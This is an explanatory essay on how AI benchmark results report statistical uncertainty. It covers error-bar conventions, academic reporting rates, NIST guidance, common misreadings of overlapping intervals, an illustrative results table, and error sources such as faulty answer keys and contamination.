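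The error bars in METR's report and in the Opus 5 card's charts are 95% intervals. No other report in the survey used 95% intervals for its error bars, so readers can't assume that two error bars from different organisations mean the same thing.

### Academic papers

Academic benchmark papers have reported even less about their uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

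The 16% is about 71 papers. It would include a paper that only gave standard deviations, so fewer than 16% may have tested whether one model was better than another.

Because the review covers every paper that met its criteria, the main uncertainty is in how the reviewers classified them. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean they agreed about 76% of the time. Agreement may have been better on whether a paper contains error bars than on vaguer questions, but the true share of papers with error bars could well be several points higher or lower than reported.

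The review also can't show whether practice has improved, because its papers date from 2024 or earlier and Miller's recommendations appeared only in November 2024. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many of the most widely quoted ones.

It also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Interval formulas assume that the questions are drawn at random.

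### Official guidance

Government bodies began to address this in 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, NIST found that evaluations often rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty adequately. In their framework for NIST, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, including whether a score is meant to describe the benchmark's fixed set of questions or similar questions in general.

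In their NIST analysis, Keller and colleagues favour a mixed model, like the one Długosz and colleagues fitted to GSM-Symbolic. A mixed model estimates how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from an AI model's inconsistency. Arawjo notes that the NIST analysis covers only right-or-wrong answers. He also notes Keller and colleagues' warning that very small benchmarks limit what any non-Bayesian method can achieve.

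A second NIST document, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers the whole process of running a benchmark. NIST described the practices in the draft as preliminary and voluntary, and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that evaluators should make reliability an objective from the start. Two models that both average 80% differ in a way that matters to users if one solves the same 80% of tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably. Results for each question and run would reveal this difference, but an interval around each average would not.

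Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST recommend 95% confidence intervals and correcting the errors of AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. The guidelines do not recommend methods for small samples, so an evaluator with 20 questions could follow them and still publish a Wald interval of zero width. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to report the sample size, justify the statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score, but they also do not specify a method.

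### Misreading an error bar

Readers can easily mistake a bar of one standard error for a 95% interval, as with LangChain's charts. In repeated samples, such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time.

When error bars show one standard error, bars that don't overlap are not proof of a difference. If two scores each have a standard error of s, their bars stop overlapping when the scores are 2s apart. The difference between independent scores has a standard error of 1.41s, so a difference of 2s is only 1.4 standard errors, which gives p = 0.16. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. If both scores had a standard error of 3.5 points, their bars would overlap by less than half a point, but a comparison that treats the scores as independent would give p = 0.18.

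A second mistake is to treat variation between runs as the total uncertainty. In the earlier example of 30 questions run 32 times, this gave a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 5.4, because it left out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Chart labels don't always make clear which kind of variation the error bars show. Arawjo quotes one from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". This probably means that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed, in which case the bars show only prediction noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists computer hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation, so five runs on the same machines with the same judge would miss some of it.

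The opposite mistake is to read overlapping 95% intervals as a tie. If two independent scores have the same standard error s, each interval extends 1.96s from its score, so the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.9s. But the gap is significant at the 5% level from

$$1.96\times\sqrt{s^2+s^2}=2.8s.$$

If two models score 60% and 73%, each with a standard error of 4 points, their 95% confidence intervals are 52% to 68% and 65% to 81%. These intervals overlap, but the difference between the scores has a p-value of 0.02. If the scores were just far enough apart for the intervals to touch without overlapping, the p-value would be about 0.006.

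In a paired comparison, the overlap is even less informative. If the two models' question scores have a correlation of r, the standard error of the gap is s√(2 − 2r). The table uses the range of correlations that Anthropic reported for leading models.

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 | Gap at which 95% intervals separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.41s | 2.8s | 3.9s |
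| Paired, correlation 0.3 | 1.18s | 2.3s | 3.9s |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 1.00s | 2.0s | 3.9s |
| Paired, correlation 0.7 | 0.77s | 1.5s | 3.9s |

When two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of 0.7, the gap between them can be significant even if it is well under half the size needed to separate their intervals. To judge whether one model beat the other, the reader therefore needs an interval for the difference, because neither kind of bar on the individual scores is enough.

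### A results table with the uncertainty included

This example uses invented numbers to show how a developer could report a comparison of two models in two categories. The benchmark consists of templates, each of which has two variants and is either easy or hard.

| | Geometry | Algebra | Geometry minus algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 240 | |
| Clusters (templates) | 30 | 120 | |
| Runs per question, each model | 4 | 4 | |
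| Model A's accuracy | 62.5% | 80.0% | |
| Model B's accuracy | 50.0% | 75.0% | |
| A's lead (95% interval) | 12.5 points (3.0 to 22.0) | 5.0 points (1.0 to 9.0) | 7.5 points (−2.7 to 17.7) |
| Corrected p-value | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| A's lead at equal difficulty (95% interval) | 9.5 points (0.6 to 18.4) | 5.5 points (1.2 to 9.8) | 4.0 points (−5.7 to 13.7) |
| Method | Paired t-interval on template averages | Paired t-interval on template averages | t-interval for two independent leads |
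| Difficulty adjustment | Reweighted to 60% easy, 40% hard | Reweighted to 60% easy, 40% hard | Same weights in both |
| Comparisons made | 3 planned comparisons of unadjusted leads, with Holm's correction for p-values only | | |

To calculate the interval for geometry, the analyst averages each model's eight answers (two variants, four runs each) for each of the 30 templates and subtracts B's average from A's. The 30 differences have a standard deviation of 25.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 25.4/√30, or 4.6 points. Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.05 for 30 templates, which makes the margin 9.5 points. The algebra interval uses the same method with 120 templates.

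The full table supports the claim that A is better in both categories, but the difference between its leads in geometry and algebra could easily be due to chance. Readers who saw only the four accuracies would be tempted to conclude that A's advantage is mainly in geometry. Part of the difference also comes from the mix of questions. A's lead is larger on hard questions in both categories, and two thirds of the geometry questions are hard, compared with one third of the algebra questions. With the same mix in both categories, the difference shrinks from 7.5 points to 4.0.

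The adjustment is needed only for comparing the categories. Within geometry, both models answered the same questions, so neither had an easier test.

The number of comparisons should include any settings the developer tried and left out. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Cognition ran each model at five levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model works. Anthropic's headline figures use each model's best level. If all five levels were equally good and the noise in their scores were independent, the best score would be 1.2 standard errors too high on average. Anthropic also published the scores at every level, so readers can compare them with the headline figures.

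The developer should also release the individual results where this wouldn't expose secret questions. Readers could then calculate any interval in this table, or compare model A with a third model tested on the same questions. A spreadsheet is enough, with one row for each question, model and run, and columns for the score, cluster and difficulty level. If the questions must stay secret, anonymous question numbers work just as well.

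### Do error bars clutter the table?

The summary table for Opus 5 already has 17 rows and four models. Four models make six pairs, so giving an interval for the difference between each pair in every row would mean up to 102 more entries, which few people would read.

A developer doesn't need to print the interval for every pair of models in the main table. The standard errors for Terminal-Bench-Science take up one line in a footnote. For a new model, the most useful addition is a column of 17 entries giving the interval for its lead over the previous version. The other pairs can go in an appendix. Developers could also save space by rounding. On OfficeQA Pro, which has 133 questions, Opus 5 scored 66.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 66.2%, a gap of about one question. Rounding these scores to 67% and 66% would remove decimals that imply more precision than the test has.

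Bolding only the highest score in a row can mislead, because it suggests a clear winner however small the lead. A developer could instead bold the best score and every score that isn't significantly different from it, with a note that this doesn't prove the models are equally accurate.

There is better evidence that the usual error bars are a problem in charts. Arawjo's post cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), in which people judged differences more accurately from gradient plots than from bar charts with error bars. A gradient plot shows the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out beyond its ends. On a bar chart, people tend to think values inside the bar are more likely than values the same distance above it, and they treat the end of an error bar as a sharp limit. These findings support changing how charts show uncertainty, but not leaving it out.

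### Do they hide larger errors?

A more serious objection to error bars is that they make a score look trustworthy even when they don't account for bigger problems. The Opus 5 card has many examples. Anthropic corrected reference answers in RiemannBench, which has only 25 problems, so each is worth 4 points. In another test, it fixed a bug that had cut off long documents, and scores rose significantly. In a third, it fixed a typo that had mislabelled camera positions. It dropped 34 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks because even the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. It also notes that the choice of AI judge can shift scores on the research benchmark DRACO by 10 to 25 points.

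None of these errors would widen a confidence interval, so a developer with 1,000 questions and a faulty judge would get a narrow interval around the wrong number. A score's label can also mislead readers. Vonk notes that the cybersecurity results in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2, which lacks the safeguards that ordinary users get.

How much an error distorts a comparison depends on whether it affects both models equally. In DRACO, changing the judge did not change the ranking of the systems. Wrong answer keys often have little effect on the gap between two models. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and every right answer to those questions is marked wrong. Models with true accuracies of 70% and 60% would score 66.5% and 57%, so the gap would shrink only from 10 points to 9.5. That half-point change is much smaller than the chance error on a few hundred questions.

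Contamination is worse because it can favour one model. If a tenth of the questions leaked into one model's training data, and it would otherwise have answered 60% of them correctly, memorising the answers would add 4 points to its score. The interval for the difference between the two models would be shifted 4 points in its favour, and adding questions with the same leak rate would narrow the interval without correcting the shift.

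These problems need separate remedies. Bean and colleagues recommend tests for contamination and a set of questions that the benchmark's makers keep private. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers can also rerun older models after fixing a bug, as Anthropic did with the cut-off documents.

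Leaving out the error bar doesn't fix these problems, because a bare score of 72.7% doesn't account for wrong answer keys or leaked questions either. The interval is the least uncertainty readers should assume. A note beside it can list what it leaves out, such as the choice of judge or known faults in the questions. If a gap is small enough to be explained by chance alone, the reader can disregard it without investigating the other sources of error.
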